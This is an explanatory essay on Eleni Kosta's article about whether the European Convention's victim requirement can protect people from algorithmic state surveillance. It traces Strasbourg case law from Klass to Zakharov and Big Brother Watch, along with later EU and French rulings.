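# Eleni Kosta's "Algorithmic state surveillance": who can claim a human-rights violation when an algorithm does the watching?

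## What is the article, and who could bring a surveillance case when it was written?

In *Algorithmic state surveillance*, Eleni Kosta (2022) asks whether European human-rights law can still protect people once states use algorithms to watch them. Under that law, only the victim of a violation may complain. Kosta argues that the law cannot protect people effectively while it depends on finding a victim, and she calls for rethinking who can bring a claim.

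Kosta is a professor of technology law and human rights at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Her article concerns the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty whose Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. People who say that a state has violated their Convention rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court), usually after trying the national courts. Kosta focuses on an early step in that process, when the judges decide whether the applicant may complain at all. She proposes no finished reform and ends with questions for further research.

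Kosta had taken up the idea before the article, in her inaugural lecture at Tilburg, *Surveilling masses and unveiling human rights*, on 15 December 2017. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about British and American surveillance programmes had led a number of civil-rights groups to bring cases in Strasbourg, which were still pending at the time of the lecture. Kosta discussed several of them, including *Big Brother Watch*, which comes up again below. Tilburg University's press release for the lecture, *Secret surveillance methods in the Digital Age*, already contains roughly the article's question, which is whether protection will stay with the individual, as in the Court's traditional approach, or whether the law will come to protect groups of people whom an algorithm has sorted together.

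*Regulation & Governance* accepted *Algorithmic state surveillance* on 30 May 2020, published it online on 7 July 2020, and included it in a special issue on algorithmic regulation in January 2022 (volume 16, issue 1, pages 212-224). The issue's editors, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), use the term in *Algorithmic regulation* to cover both the regulation of algorithms and regulation by means of them. The 2022 date can mislead readers about how current the article's case law is, because it stops before several major rulings. These include *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), in which the Grand Chamber, the largest panel of the European Court of Human Rights, decided that case afresh.

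### Agency and the victim requirement

Kosta uses "agency" to mean the capacity to bring a human-rights claim, not free will or the power of software to act by itself. Agency in this sense is a matter of admissibility, the stage at which the Court decides whether to hear a complaint. It requires an identified person or body who is also the victim of a violation. Someone whom the state has wronged, but who cannot show any connection to the wrong, may therefore lose before the judges have looked at what the state did.

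The requirement comes from Article 34 of the Convention. A person, a non-governmental organisation or a group of individuals may apply to the European Court of Human Rights if they claim to be the victim of a violation. The Court's guide *Article 34 Potential victims*, which its Registry last updated in February 2026, lists three categories of victim, depending on whether the violation affects them directly, indirectly or potentially. All of them need a sufficiently direct link to the harm, but they do not need to have suffered any loss.

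Article 34 rules out the *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public at large against a law that appears to break the Convention. For the same reason, the Court does not normally review a law *in abstracto*, without asking what it did to the applicant. The Registry's guide illustrates this with a Swiss climate case from 2024. The applicants could not bring a case merely as members of a class with a legitimate interest in seeing the harm stop, because with climate change that class could include virtually anybody. The same is true of a law that lets the state listen to every telephone, yet the Court has allowed people to bring surveillance cases.

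Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Northern Ireland, was an ordinary potential victim. In 1981 he could complain about a law against homosexual acts without waiting to be prosecuted, because he knew the law applied to him and had either to obey it or risk a trial. A person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know that a surveillance law is being applied to them, and the state intends to keep them from finding out.

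### How secret surveillance forced exceptions

The Court faced this problem in 1978, in *Klass and Others v. Germany*. A group of German lawyers complained about a law that allowed the authorities to open mail and listen to calls, but they could not allege that anyone had done this to them. The Court allowed them to bring the case anyway, reasoning that if secrecy made surveillance unchallengeable, Article 8 "could to a large extent be reduced to a nullity". It quotes this passage at length in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, *Reports of Judgments and Decisions*, 2018). Under the German law, the authorities could monitor anyone in the Federal Republic without that person finding out. The law therefore directly affected every user of the post and the telephone, and the threat of surveillance was enough to restrict free communication. The lawyers still lost, because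 the Court found the German safeguards adequate.

*Klass* did not settle how broadly people could bring surveillance cases, and two approaches developed in parallel. Under one, applicants who alleged that the state had actually tapped their phones or kept files on them had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that it had. Both the Court and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, applied this test. Applicants did not have to prove interception, but a general fear of the security services was not enough, and several British applicants failed in the 1990s. Alison Halford, a senior British police officer, succeeded in 1997 in her complaint about her office telephones but failed in the one about her home telephone.

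Other applicants challenged the legislation in general, as civil-liberties groups from Britain and Ireland did in *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008). In those cases the Court returned to *Klass* and held that the mere existence of the system threatened everyone to whom the law might apply. That threat counted as an interference with their rights, whatever the authorities had done to them. How much applicants had to show depended a good deal on how they framed the complaint, and some made both kinds of complaint at once.

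The Court began to correct this in *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010). The applicant suspected interception because local calls were not reaching him while time-wasting hoax calls were. The Court asked whether he could have challenged the surveillance in the United Kingdom and what risk he ran of being a target, rather than only how likely interception was. It reasoned that where nobody can bring such a challenge in the national system, the public has some reason to suspect abuse, and the Strasbourg Court should examine the case more closely even if the actual risk is low. The Court allowed Kennedy, too, to bring his complaint, but ruled against him.

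### The Zakharov test

Roman Zakharov was the editor-in-chief of a publishing company and chaired the St Petersburg branch of a foundation that monitors press freedom. He sued three Russian mobile-phone operators for installing equipment through which the Federal Security Service could listen to any call without prior judicial authorisation. The Russian courts dismissed his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his own calls. In December 2015 the Grand Chamber used his case to replace the two approaches with a single one, built on *Kennedy*. The mere existence of secret surveillance, or of a law permitting it, can make someone a victim under two conditions, which the European Court of Human Rights set out in this order:

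- The law must be capable of affecting the applicant. Either the applicant belongs to a group of persons whom the law targets, or the law directly affects all users of communication services because the state can intercept anyone's communications.
- The Court takes account of the remedies available in the applicant's own country, and adjusts the degree of its scrutiny to how effective they are.

The judgment presents both as conditions, but the one about remedies determines what else the applicant has to show.

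If the country offers no effective remedy, the applicant does not have to show any personal risk. This was Zakharov's position. Russian law exposed every user of a Russian mobile network to interception, and it gave people who suspected surveillance no effective way to challenge it, partly because the authorities did not tell them about it unless a recording was used as evidence in a criminal case against them. Zakharov could therefore bring his case simply because he used a mobile phone. The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Article 8.

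If the country does have an effective remedy, a general suspicion of abuse is harder to justify because a national body can investigate despite the secrecy. The case for an exception is then weaker, and the applicant must show that "due to his personal situation, he is potentially at risk" of surveillance. This is easier to show than a reasonable likelihood that surveillance took place, but the applicant must still identify something about his own circumstances that could put him at risk.

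As a result, the judges cannot always decide who may complain before examining the complaint. To decide whether Zakharov was a victim, they had to decide whether Russian remedies worked. That was also a large part of the dispute about whether Russia had violated his rights, so they took the two questions together. Someone who is a victim only because a law exists may also receive little. Russia argued that Zakharov should get no damages because the law had not personally affected him. The Court held, by sixteen votes to one, that the finding of a violation was sufficient satisfaction, though it awarded him his legal costs.

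### Judge Dedov's doubt

Judge Dmitry Dedov of the European Court of Human Rights voted with the majority but was uneasy about its approach. In his separate opinion, he argued that examining a law in the abstract produces something closer to an expert report than a judgment. He thought political bodies such as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe should debate the general quality of surveillance law, while judges should find a particular interference and then ask whether it was lawful and necessary. He thought it ethically unacceptable for judges to presume, without knowing the facts, that every citizen of a country could be under unlawful surveillance, and he wanted the Court to develop the "reasonable likelihood" approach instead.

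His best evidence was the Court's own record. In *Klass* and *Kennedy* the judges reviewed and approved the German and British systems, and both countries later had major surveillance scandals. This is a serious point even for people who don't share his conclusion, because a court that reviews a regime on paper can approve safeguards that fail in practice. Letting more people challenge a law in the abstract therefore does not guarantee that anyone finds out what the state is doing.

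Dedov also argued that the scandals confirm that the person concerned will learn of the interception sooner or later. The evidence for this is much weaker. One of his examples was the German chancellor, who was not a typical target, and the disclosures about Britain revealed that a programme existed, but not whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. His reasons for finding a violation were also close to the majority's. He did so partly because the Russian courts had refused to address the substance of Zakharov's allegations, and partly because Russian society widely suspected surveillance of people in public life. He even criticised the US Supreme Court for turning away human-rights, legal and media organisations in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), where the plaintiffs had argued that their work made them likely targets.

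### The test at work

The Court applied the new test within weeks, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (January 2016). Two staff members of a watchdog organisation complained about a law on anti-terrorist surveillance that let the authorities describe their targets simply as a "range of persons". The Court noted the nature of the applicants' work but did not rely on it. It accepted that the two could claim to be victims because the law could affect anyone in Hungary and people had no independent body to complain to about interception, and the applicants won the case.

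*Big Brother Watch* is the example for the branch that applies where a country has an effective remedy. The European Court of Human Rights' *Some aspects of UK surveillance regimes violate Convention* (2018) explains that journalists and rights organisations were challenging three British regimes: bulk interception, in which the state collects and searches the communications of very many people; the sharing of intelligence with foreign governments; and the power to obtain communications data from service providers, such as who contacted whom and when. On 13 September 2018, a Chamber, the Court's ordinary seven-judge panel, held that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British body that hears complaints about surveillance, was an effective remedy. It therefore asked the applicants to show a potential risk arising from their own situation for the regimes on intelligence sharing and communications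 data.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and one of its reporters, Alice Ross, had complained about the power to obtain communications data, which they wrongly described as a power of interception. The British government replied that they had given no factual basis for thinking that anyone had obtained their data, and that they belonged to no group the law targeted. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted them as victims, because many public authorities could request data on fairly wide grounds and the applicants had reported on CIA torture, counterterrorism, drone warfare and the Iraq war logs. An authority might request their data directly, or obtain it by requesting the data of someone they had been in contact with.

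The journalists had not first taken their complaint to the British tribunal, but the Chamber excused them because of special circumstances. They still had to show more to bring their case because the tribunal existed. If the Chamber had judged the tribunal ineffective, they would not have needed to mention their reporting.

The applicants who challenged intelligence sharing could bring their case for similar reasons. They also had unusual evidence, because the tribunal had already established that British agencies had intercepted communications from at least two of them and selected those communications for examination. The Chamber saw no reason to think that these two were of interest to the agencies themselves, but they could have been in contact with people who were.

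In 2018, an applicant's personal situation meant, in practice, a line of work and a circle of contacts, which the applicant knew about and could describe to a court. But the same judgment also describes automated searches picking people out. In the bulk regime, as the European Court of Human Rights described it, the agencies tapped a small percentage of the cables that carry internet traffic, and automatic filters discarded much of that traffic almost at once. Computers then ran simple and complex searches on the rest and discarded whatever did not match. An analyst looked at the material only after these steps. The Chamber's greatest concern about this regime was that nobody independent oversaw the search criteria, and it found a violation of Article 8. But it treated automated searching as a matter of safeguards, separate from the question of who counts as a victim. Kosta considers the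 two together and concludes that focusing on victim status offers no viable solution once a state uses AI for its surveillance.

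## Why does Kosta think algorithms break the idea of a known victim?

The journalists in *Big Brother Watch* could tell the Court why an agency might want their data. Kosta is concerned with people who could give no such account, because software singled them out for a pattern in their data and nobody told them what the pattern was. Set out in steps, the argument of *Algorithmic state surveillance* runs like this:

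1. Under the Convention, only an identified person or body with some link to a violation can bring a claim.
2. Because surveillance is secret, the Court relies on two safeguards to help people use that right: notification, which means telling them afterwards that they were under surveillance, and redress, which means access to a body that can examine their complaint.
3. Surveillance by algorithm sorts people into groups that form while the software processes the data. The members don't know they belong, the membership changes, and the authorities may not know who the members are either.
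4. Notification needs a known addressee, and such a group may not have one.
5. Redress needs someone who suspects surveillance, and the members have no reason to suspect it.
6. Complaints against a law as such (*in abstracto* claims) do not fill the gap, because applicants still need some indication that the measure concerns them.
7. A system of protection that depends on finding a victim therefore cannot protect people effectively against this kind of surveillance, and the law needs a new way of thinking about agency.

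The argument depends mostly on step 3. If the authorities always knew whom an algorithm had picked out, notification would have only the problems it had before algorithms were used.

### Groups that form inside the software

Computers searched communications in bulk long before machine learning became common. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the Strasbourg Court examined a German law that let the intelligence service search with catchwords. Officials chose the catchwords beforehand, so a supervisor could read the list and object to it. In her 2017 inaugural lecture, *Surveilling masses and unveiling human rights*, Kosta contrasts this with machine learning, where "the patterns are not predetermined, but they are technologically inferred during the processing". Neither a statute nor a warrant can describe such a search in detail. The lecture presents this mainly as a problem of foreseeability,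 the requirement that the law indicate when the state may watch people. In the later article, Kosta asks how this kind of search affects a person who wants to complain.

An algorithmic group is a set of people whose data fit such a pattern. One might be everyone who has changed SIM cards twice this year and makes short calls late at night. These people have never met and have no name for themselves, and next month the software may group them differently. Article 34 allows a "group of individuals" to apply to the Court, but the phrase refers to people who know they share a grievance and decide to complain together.

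Kosta also draws on a distinction by Karen Yeung, who co-edited the special issue. In an earlier article, *Algorithmic regulation: A critical interrogation*, Yeung sorts systems into eight types, based on two options at each of three stages. The standard a system enforces may be fixed or adaptive. Its monitoring may use historic data or predictions from inferred data. It may then impose a consequence automatically or recommend one to a human. Yeung calls a system reactive if it detects violations and pre-emptive if it predicts behaviour.

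A speed camera is a simple reactive system. It compares a car's speed with the limit, and the driver receives a fine with the place, time and rule on it, all of which the driver can dispute. A pre-emptive system estimates what somebody may do. That person has no past event to connect with the surveillance, and if the authorities lose interest, nothing happens afterwards to alert the person.

This order of events also fits badly with the safeguards in *Zakharov*, where the European Court of Human Rights held that whoever authorises an interception must be able to check for reasonable suspicion against the person concerned, and that the authorisation must identify a specific person or a single set of premises. In a pre-emptive search, the authorities search first and identify suspects from the results.

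Kosta's argument is much stronger for systems that predict and adapt than for those that apply a fixed standard. When software checks calls against a list of known telephone numbers, for example, the authorities can say in advance whose numbers are on the list.

### Why notification and redress need somebody who is known

The Court does not require states to notify everyone. In *Zakharov* it accepted that a threat may last for decades after the surveillance stops, and that a notice could expose an agency's methods or even its agents. But the authorities should notify people once they can do so without endangering the purpose of the surveillance. Under the German law in *Klass*, an independent commission decided when this was possible. It could do so because each file concerned a particular person. If software has grouped accounts and nobody has linked them to people, the commission has nobody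 to notify.

Kosta's lecture includes some evidence that this is a practical difficulty. In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, required authorities that obtain retained communications data to notify the people affected once this no longer endangers the investigation. *Surveilling masses and unveiling human rights* recounts that in September 2017, in a case about bulk data, the British Investigatory Powers Tribunal called this requirement "very damaging to national security" and doubted that it could work for bulk data at all. That doubt is closer to Kosta's point than the familiar national-security argument for secrecy, and it came from a body that hears complaints about British surveillance.

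The European Court of Human Rights had found the lack of any duty to notify people of surveillance incompatible with the Convention in cases against Bulgaria and Romania. It accepted the British system in *Kennedy*, however, because anyone who suspected interception could go to the tribunal without having received a notice. Kosta objects that people need a reason to suspect interception. Kennedy had noticed missed calls and hoax calls, but a person whose records briefly matched a pattern has no such evidence.

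*Zakharov* shows how badly a remedy can work when it depends on what people know. Russian prosecutors could inspect the security service's counter-intelligence interceptions only after an individual complained, and the Court thought complaints were unlikely because nobody received notice. Russians could ask the authorities for information about an interception only if they already knew the facts of the operation. None of this involved an algorithm, so part of Kosta's criticism applies to secret surveillance in general. Algorithms add a large number of people whom the authorities single out and then drop. These people will never see the evidence in a criminal trial, which was one of the few ways a Russian could learn of an interception.

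A partial answer to Kosta is that a body like the British tribunal can accept a complaint from somebody with very little evidence, then search the agencies' records for that person. This works only if the agencies keep records that the tribunal can search by person.

### Can people challenge the law itself?

Kosta is not satisfied with *in abstracto* claims, although they seem to suit this situation because the applicant doesn't have to prove that the surveillance reached them. She observes that the applicants who succeeded were journalists, campaigners or others with a special interest in rights. The cases support this. Zakharov told the Court that his work for a press-freedom foundation put him at greater risk of interception. Szabó and Vissy worked for a watchdog organisation. The ten human-rights organisations that went to the British tribunal after the Snowden disclosures relied partly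 on their contacts with lawyers, whistle-blowers and victims of abuse.

But these people did not always get into court because of what they said about themselves. Zakharov needed only to use a mobile phone. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that fear of surveillance might affect a watchdog's work, but it treated the law as affecting every user, "whether or not the applicants belong to a targeted group". Anyone whom an algorithm singles out by their telephone records is a telephone user, so in a country without effective remedies they can already apply, even without knowing about the algorithm. Kosta came close to saying this in her lecture, where she wrote that *Zakharov* made it difficult to reject mass-surveillance cases as inadmissible.

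Kosta replies that applicants still need some indication that the measure concerns them. This is easy to meet if their country has no effective remedies, because using the telephone is indication enough. It is a real obstacle if the country has an effective remedy, because the applicant must then point to a personal risk, as the British journalists did. Someone who is at risk because they fit a pattern in the software can't point to that risk without knowing the pattern. This is the best part of Kosta's argument. Oddly, it means that the better a country's own complaints body is, the harder it becomes for such a person to reach Strasbourg, although they can at least take a vague suspicion to the national body.

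The list of successful applicants is weaker evidence than Kosta's use of it suggests. It shows who had the lawyers, motive and patience to bring a case (Zakharov applied in 2006 and got his judgment in 2015), not who was allowed to. A ruling that a surveillance law violates the Convention can also help every user of the network, whoever brought the case. Still, if hardly anyone outside a small professional circle ever uses a right, that is relevant to how well it protects people.

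*In abstracto* review has another limit, which follows from what Kosta wrote in 2017 about statutes and warrants. Judges who review a law in the abstract examine its text and safeguards, and can ask whether somebody independent checks the search criteria. But if a particular pattern appears nowhere in the law and no applicant knows about it, judges can't ask whether it wrongly drew in thousands of people.

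### An invented example

In an invented example, a country has 10 million mobile subscribers. Every week, software scans everyone's call records and flags the 10,000 people (0.1%) whose records best fit a pattern. The pattern changes as new data come in, so the flagged group changes from week to week. Analysts open 200 of the flagged files.

The idea of a known victim still works quite well for the scan of all 10 million, because everyone scanned is a victim and the state can identify them from the telephone companies' subscriber lists. If the law is public, the subscribers can also work out that the scan includes them. If the country has no effective remedy, any of them can complain to the Strasbourg court.

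Each week, the software flags 9,800 people whose files nobody opens. The state holds their account numbers, perhaps only for the few seconds the software needs to rank them, but no official has seen their names, and the subscribers don't know they were flagged. If the software never flagged the same person twice, it would flag about 510,000 such people in a year, or roughly one subscriber in twenty. If it kept flagging mostly the same people, the number would be far lower. Unless the system stores the weekly lists, nobody, including the agency running it, can tell which is true. These people can complain about the law because they are subscribers, but they can't complain about having been flagged. Notifying them would create another problem, since the state would have to attach names to accounts it otherwise had no reason to identify.

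The 200 people whose files the analysts open are in a more familiar position. An official has read about each of them, so the state knows who they are, although they don't know about the surveillance. The state could notify them later, as the German authorities could in *Klass*. If they suspected surveillance, they could complain to a tribunal, which would find a file.

Kosta's argument therefore fits the 9,800 best. Others have more at stake, at least under the European Court of Human Rights' approach in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), where the judges reasoned that the intrusion grows as bulk interception moves through its stages. Flagging is also usually a step towards identifying people. In her lecture, Kosta adopts a definition by Roger Clarke, a writer on surveillance and privacy, in which authorities generally watch large groups to identify individuals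 of interest. On that definition, the state does end up with names, but only for a few of the people it sorted.

### Three different claims

The example helps to separate three claims that *Algorithmic state surveillance* runs together.

**People do not know that the state is watching them.** This was the problem in *Klass* in 1978, and the Court has partly addressed it by letting people complain without proving that they were intercepted. Algorithms make it worse because they increase the number of people the state briefly singles out and never contacts. But it is still the same problem, and it doesn't by itself show that the idea of a victim no longer works.

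**The state itself may not know whom it affected.** This problem is much newer, though it has precedents. Some Russian courts authorised the interception of all telephone calls in an area where a crime had taken place, without naming anyone. How much the state knows depends on how it builds the system and what it records. In Zakharov's case, a ministerial order required that the interception equipment keep no log, though Russia could have decided otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights found that this made it impossible for supervisors to discover interceptions that no judge had authorised. The invented country could store each week's list of flagged accounts with the version of the software that produced it, and a tribunal could then tell a complainant whether they were on it. The log would be sensitive, and with some machine-learning systems it would show that the software flagged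 an account but not give a reason that a judge could assess. Even so, a duty to keep records would solve much of this problem without changing who may bring a claim.

**The harm falls on a group.** It would remain even if the state identified and notified every person it flagged. Suppose the invented country wrote to all 10,000 flagged people every week, but its software flagged the residents of one immigrant district at five times the rate of everybody else. Each letter would tell one person about one short automated check, which many people would shrug off. The wrong lies in the difference between the rates, which no single letter would reveal. Neighbours whom the software never flagged might also start to watch what they say on the telephone, and they would get no letter.

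Kosta comes nearest to this last claim when she writes that algorithmic surveillance "creates groups, whose rights need to be protected", but she leaves open whether each member needs protection or the group itself does. If the problem is only that people and authorities lack information, then better records, broader access to tribunals and a generous reading of *Zakharov* might be enough, and the law could still centre on the individual victim. Her call to rethink agency depends on the claim that the group itself needs protection. Her discussion of notification and redress supports that claim least, because both safeguards are about reaching individuals.

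### What Kosta proposes

Kosta concludes that effective protection needs "a new way of thinking about agency". She proposes further research and raises questions to guide it. She does not propose a new admissibility test to replace the one in *Zakharov*, a new right for groups or a new institution.

This is still a firmer position than the one she took in 2017. In *Surveilling masses and unveiling human rights* she asked whether refining the existing guarantees would be enough or the whole system of checks and balances needed rethinking, and she was fairly optimistic that the Strasbourg Court would rise to the challenge in the British cases. By 2020 she had decided that the system needed rethinking, but left open who should be able to bring a claim instead.

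## Have the courts answered her questions since 2020?

Courts have answered some of Kosta's questions for people whom an official eventually examines, but very few for people singled out only by software. Most surveillance rulings since July 2020 concern wiretaps, stored data or human informers. The two that deal most directly with software that sorts people come from the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Strasbourg Court could have examined such software in a French case, but in December 2024 it rejected the applications on another ground.

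### Telling people that they matched

The French law in that case is close to what Kosta had in mind. Since 2015 it has allowed the authorities to have algorithms run on the networks of telephone companies and online services to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The French call these algorithms "black boxes". They process communications data but not the content of messages, and under Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code they must not identify the people behind the data. If they find a suspicious pattern, the prime minister may authorise the intelligence services to identify those people. Parliament introduced the power as an experiment, then in 2021 made it permanent and extended it to full web addresses. In 2024 it added foreign interference as a ground, on a trial basis.

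The EU Court of Justice examined this law in *La Quadrature du Net* (6 October 2020), three months after Kosta's article appeared online. It allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only while a state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision to use this analysis and issue a binding ruling. The criteria it uses must not discriminate, and a human must re-examine a match before the authorities take any measure against the person.

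The judges also said that the authorities must publish general information about the analysis but need not notify everyone whose data the software scans. If someone's data match the criteria and the authority identifies that person to study their data more closely, it must notify them individually as soon as doing so no longer endangers its work.

In the invented country with 10 million subscribers, the government would have to publish a general description of the weekly scan. It would also have to write, eventually, to the 200 people whose files the analysts open each week, which is at most 10,400 people a year. The other 9,800 people flagged each week would get no letter, because the duty to notify covers only people whose data match and who have been identified, and nobody has identified them. This limit is sensible, and every subscriber could at least learn from the published description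 that the scan exists. But the limit excludes the people for whom Kosta thought notification would fail.

In France, even the 200 had no guarantee of being notified. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France et autres requêtes* (2024), the French government accepted that French law has no procedure for notifying people of individual surveillance measures afterwards. In March 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the lack of notice did not by itself violate the Convention. The Luxembourg ruling had more effect on prior review. The Conseil d'État applied it in April 2021, and since then the prime minister has normally had to wait for the Conseil d'État's decision before approving a measure to which the French surveillance commission objects.

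### Complaints that do not depend on notice

The Strasbourg Court relies less on notification. On 25 May 2021 its Grand Chamber decided *Big Brother Watch* and a Swedish case, *Centrum för rättvisa*. As in *Kennedy*, it did not require notification where people could complain to a suitable body without having been notified. It thought this remedy might even offer better guarantees than notification, partly because bulk interception mostly concerns people abroad, and the authorities may not know where they are.

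Under the French decision, a suitable body must be independent of the executive and follow a fair procedure, in which both sides can argue their case as far as secrecy permits. It must give reasons, and its decisions must bind the authorities, including orders to stop unlawful interception and destroy the material. It may still refuse to confirm or deny that there was any surveillance. The British Investigatory Powers Tribunal met this standard, but the Swedish inspectorate did not, because it reviewed complaints about a system it also supervised and because complainants could not get reasoned decisions from it in any form.

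The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights relied on complaints but also required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at every stage of bulk interception, from the first collection of data through the automated search and the analyst's reading to storage and sharing. At each stage the authorities must assess whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. The court found three failings in the British system: no independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications did not include the categories of selectors (the terms used to search the traffic), and selectors linked to an individual did not need prior internal authorisation.

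These safeguards are a better answer to Kosta's questions than the complaints procedure, because they can protect people who never complain. A supervisor can reject a bad category of selectors without knowing whose messages it would catch.

These safeguards work less well for a search without a named target. One of the two main British systems compared traffic with identifiers of known targets, such as email addresses, and the other ran complex queries. An email address belongs to somebody, so the agency must get internal approval before using it. A query for a pattern of behaviour may not be linked to any individual, in which case that approval is not required and the main protection is the approval of the query's category. If software works out the pattern during the search, it is hard to see what useful information the agency could give the person approving the category.

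The complaints procedure still requires somebody to be suspicious enough to complain. The British tribunal had also refused to examine complaints from an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin because they lived outside the United Kingdom. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg Court held that the United Kingdom's responsibility extended to them because the alleged interception and searching took place there.

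### Software that nobody can explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union went furthest on opaque systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send booking records to a police unit in each country, and the unit checks them against databases and "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weight without human intervention or review.

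They also gave a reason that applies beyond this directive. It might be impossible to understand why such a system had produced a match. Human review could then become pointless, and passengers could lose their right to an effective judicial remedy, especially if they wanted to show that the results were discriminatory. Kosta has a similar worry about redress.

For the systems it did allow, the Court of Justice required several safeguards:

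- Staff must check every match by hand. In 2018 and 2019, at least five in six of the people whom the automated processing picked out turned out to be false positives.
- The unit must keep documentation of all the processing, including the checks by hand, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
- The person concerned must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage.
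- A court reviewing a decision must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. So must the person, except where there is a threat to state security.

If these rules applied to the invented telephone scan, staff would have to check all 10,000 matches each week, including the 9,800 people whose files nobody opens now. Documentation of this kind would make it much easier for a tribunal to find out what had happened to a complainant. The software could not revise its own pattern from week to week unless a person reviewed the change. The drawback is that officials would look at fifty times as many people.

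But the rules apply to air passengers, and much of the reasoning depends on the wording of one directive. The ban's scope is also unclear. A machine-learning model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged does not modify itself, so it may fall outside the ban, although its matches could be just as hard to explain. And the duty to help people understand the system is most useful to those the authorities make a decision about. A passenger whom staff clear after a false match may never learn of the match.

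The judgment also allows a kind of grouping that resembles Kosta's algorithmic groups. After a flight, the police may request several passengers' data together if the passengers share enough characteristics to count as one "specific case". EU law can thus treat people as a group when their data is searched, but it gives each of them a separate right to redress.

The two clearest rulings on algorithms came from the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, after associations challenged the national rules in France and Belgium and the courts there referred questions to it. Neither ruling depended on finding a victim in the Strasbourg sense, so nobody had to show that an algorithm had picked them out.

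### The black boxes in Strasbourg

The French applicants filed fourteen applications, the first on 3 October 2015, the day the intelligence law came into force. They were journalists, lawyers and bodies representing the two professions, and they complained about the whole range of surveillance powers in the law. They mentioned the algorithms as an example of a technique that did not target anyone in particular. The government replied that they were complaining about the law *in abstracto*, and that French law forbids placing journalists and lawyers under surveillance for doing their work.

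Twelve of the applicants had not used the French remedies. The other two, Jacques Follorou and Franck Johannes, were journalists for *Le Monde*. In November 2015 they asked the surveillance commission to check whether anyone was watching them unlawfully. The commission asked for their telephone numbers and proof that the lines were theirs. Three months after the complaint, it replied that it had made the necessary checks and that there had been no illegality.

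They then went to the Conseil d'État, which let them speak at a closed hearing but required them to leave before its legal adviser presented her conclusions. In October 2016 it told each of them that it had carried out the check and did not need to take any action. It gives the same answer whether there was no surveillance or the surveillance was lawful.

The record of this remedy is not encouraging. According to the commission's 2023 report, as summarised by the European Court of Human Rights, people had sent it 391 complaints since 2015, and none had led it to recommend that the authorities stop a measure. The Conseil d'État had given about forty decisions without finding anything unlawful. Yet in 2023 the commission found that services had continued surveillance after an authorisation expired, kept raw data too long and failed to complete the records that make their work traceable. Most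 of the complainants may never have been under surveillance, so the figures don't prove that the remedy is useless. But the commission found the known irregularities through inspections it began itself, which fits Kosta's doubt about redress that begins with a person's suspicion.

The Strasbourg Court nevertheless found the remedy effective in principle. The commission can only recommend that surveillance stop, but the Conseil d'État can cancel an authorisation, order the destruction of data and award compensation, and its judges can see the secret files. The Court therefore rejected the complaints of the twelve, who should have used this remedy. It also rejected those of the two journalists, who had used it but had not raised the Convention before the Conseil d'État. The decision, published on 16 January 2025, was unanimous about the twelve but not about the two journalists.

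The Court expressly left open whether the applicants were victims, since the complaints were inadmissible anyway. It did not approve the black boxes or say anything of its own about how they work. It also did not ask whether the commission could find a person whom the software had flagged but nobody had identified.

The next French applicants will first have to go to the commission and the Conseil d'État and raise their Convention arguments there. If they return to Strasbourg and the judges again find the remedy effective, they will have to show a personal risk under the Zakharov test. They cannot do that without knowing which pattern the algorithm looks for.

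### Countries without a remedy

The European Court of Human Rights is much more open to complaints from countries where people have no effective way to challenge surveillance. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (May 2024), it accepted that the mere existence of the Polish surveillance laws made the applicants victims, and found that the laws violated Article 8. The case concerned covert surveillance and the retention of communications data, rather than software that sorts people.

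*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) extended this approach to human informers. Bulgarian regulations allowed the State Agency for National Security to place its officers in private organisations as ordinary staff without telling the organisation. Green Alliance, a small environmental association, suspected that one of its staff was such an officer but had no evidence. The European Court of Human Rights noted that any organisation in the country could be a target and that none of the available remedies worked, so the association did not have to show that it was at particular risk. The judges ruled unanimously in its favour, as Vassileva (2026) notes in her commentary, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*.

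The ruling is not about algorithms, but two parts of its reasoning would also apply to secret algorithms and could help people who complain about them. The judges held that the safeguards a state needs depend on how far a technique intrudes on people's rights, "rather than its technical definition". They also did not treat the lack of evidence of abuse as decisive, because the public has no information about a secret practice.

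More countries probably resemble Bulgaria than France in this respect. In a survey of 35 states that the Court used in the Polish case, only five (France, Ireland, Serbia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom) had a court that could afterwards review surveillance carried out for national security or against the most serious crimes. Some of the others may have a non-judicial body that the Court would accept, but the survey still suggests that applicants have to show a personal risk in only a minority of European countries.

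A second Bulgarian case from 2026, *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, did not involve algorithms, but it shows how closely national remedies are tied to individuals. The chairman of a human-rights association asked whether the authorities had watched him, its members or its staff. The bureau that oversees technical surveillance told him that it could check for the others only if each asked separately. The security agency refused to say whether it held intelligence on him or the association. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 8 because Bulgarian law did not effectively protect people against arbitrary processing of their data by the agency. The vote was five to two, according to The Sofia Globe's *European court*.

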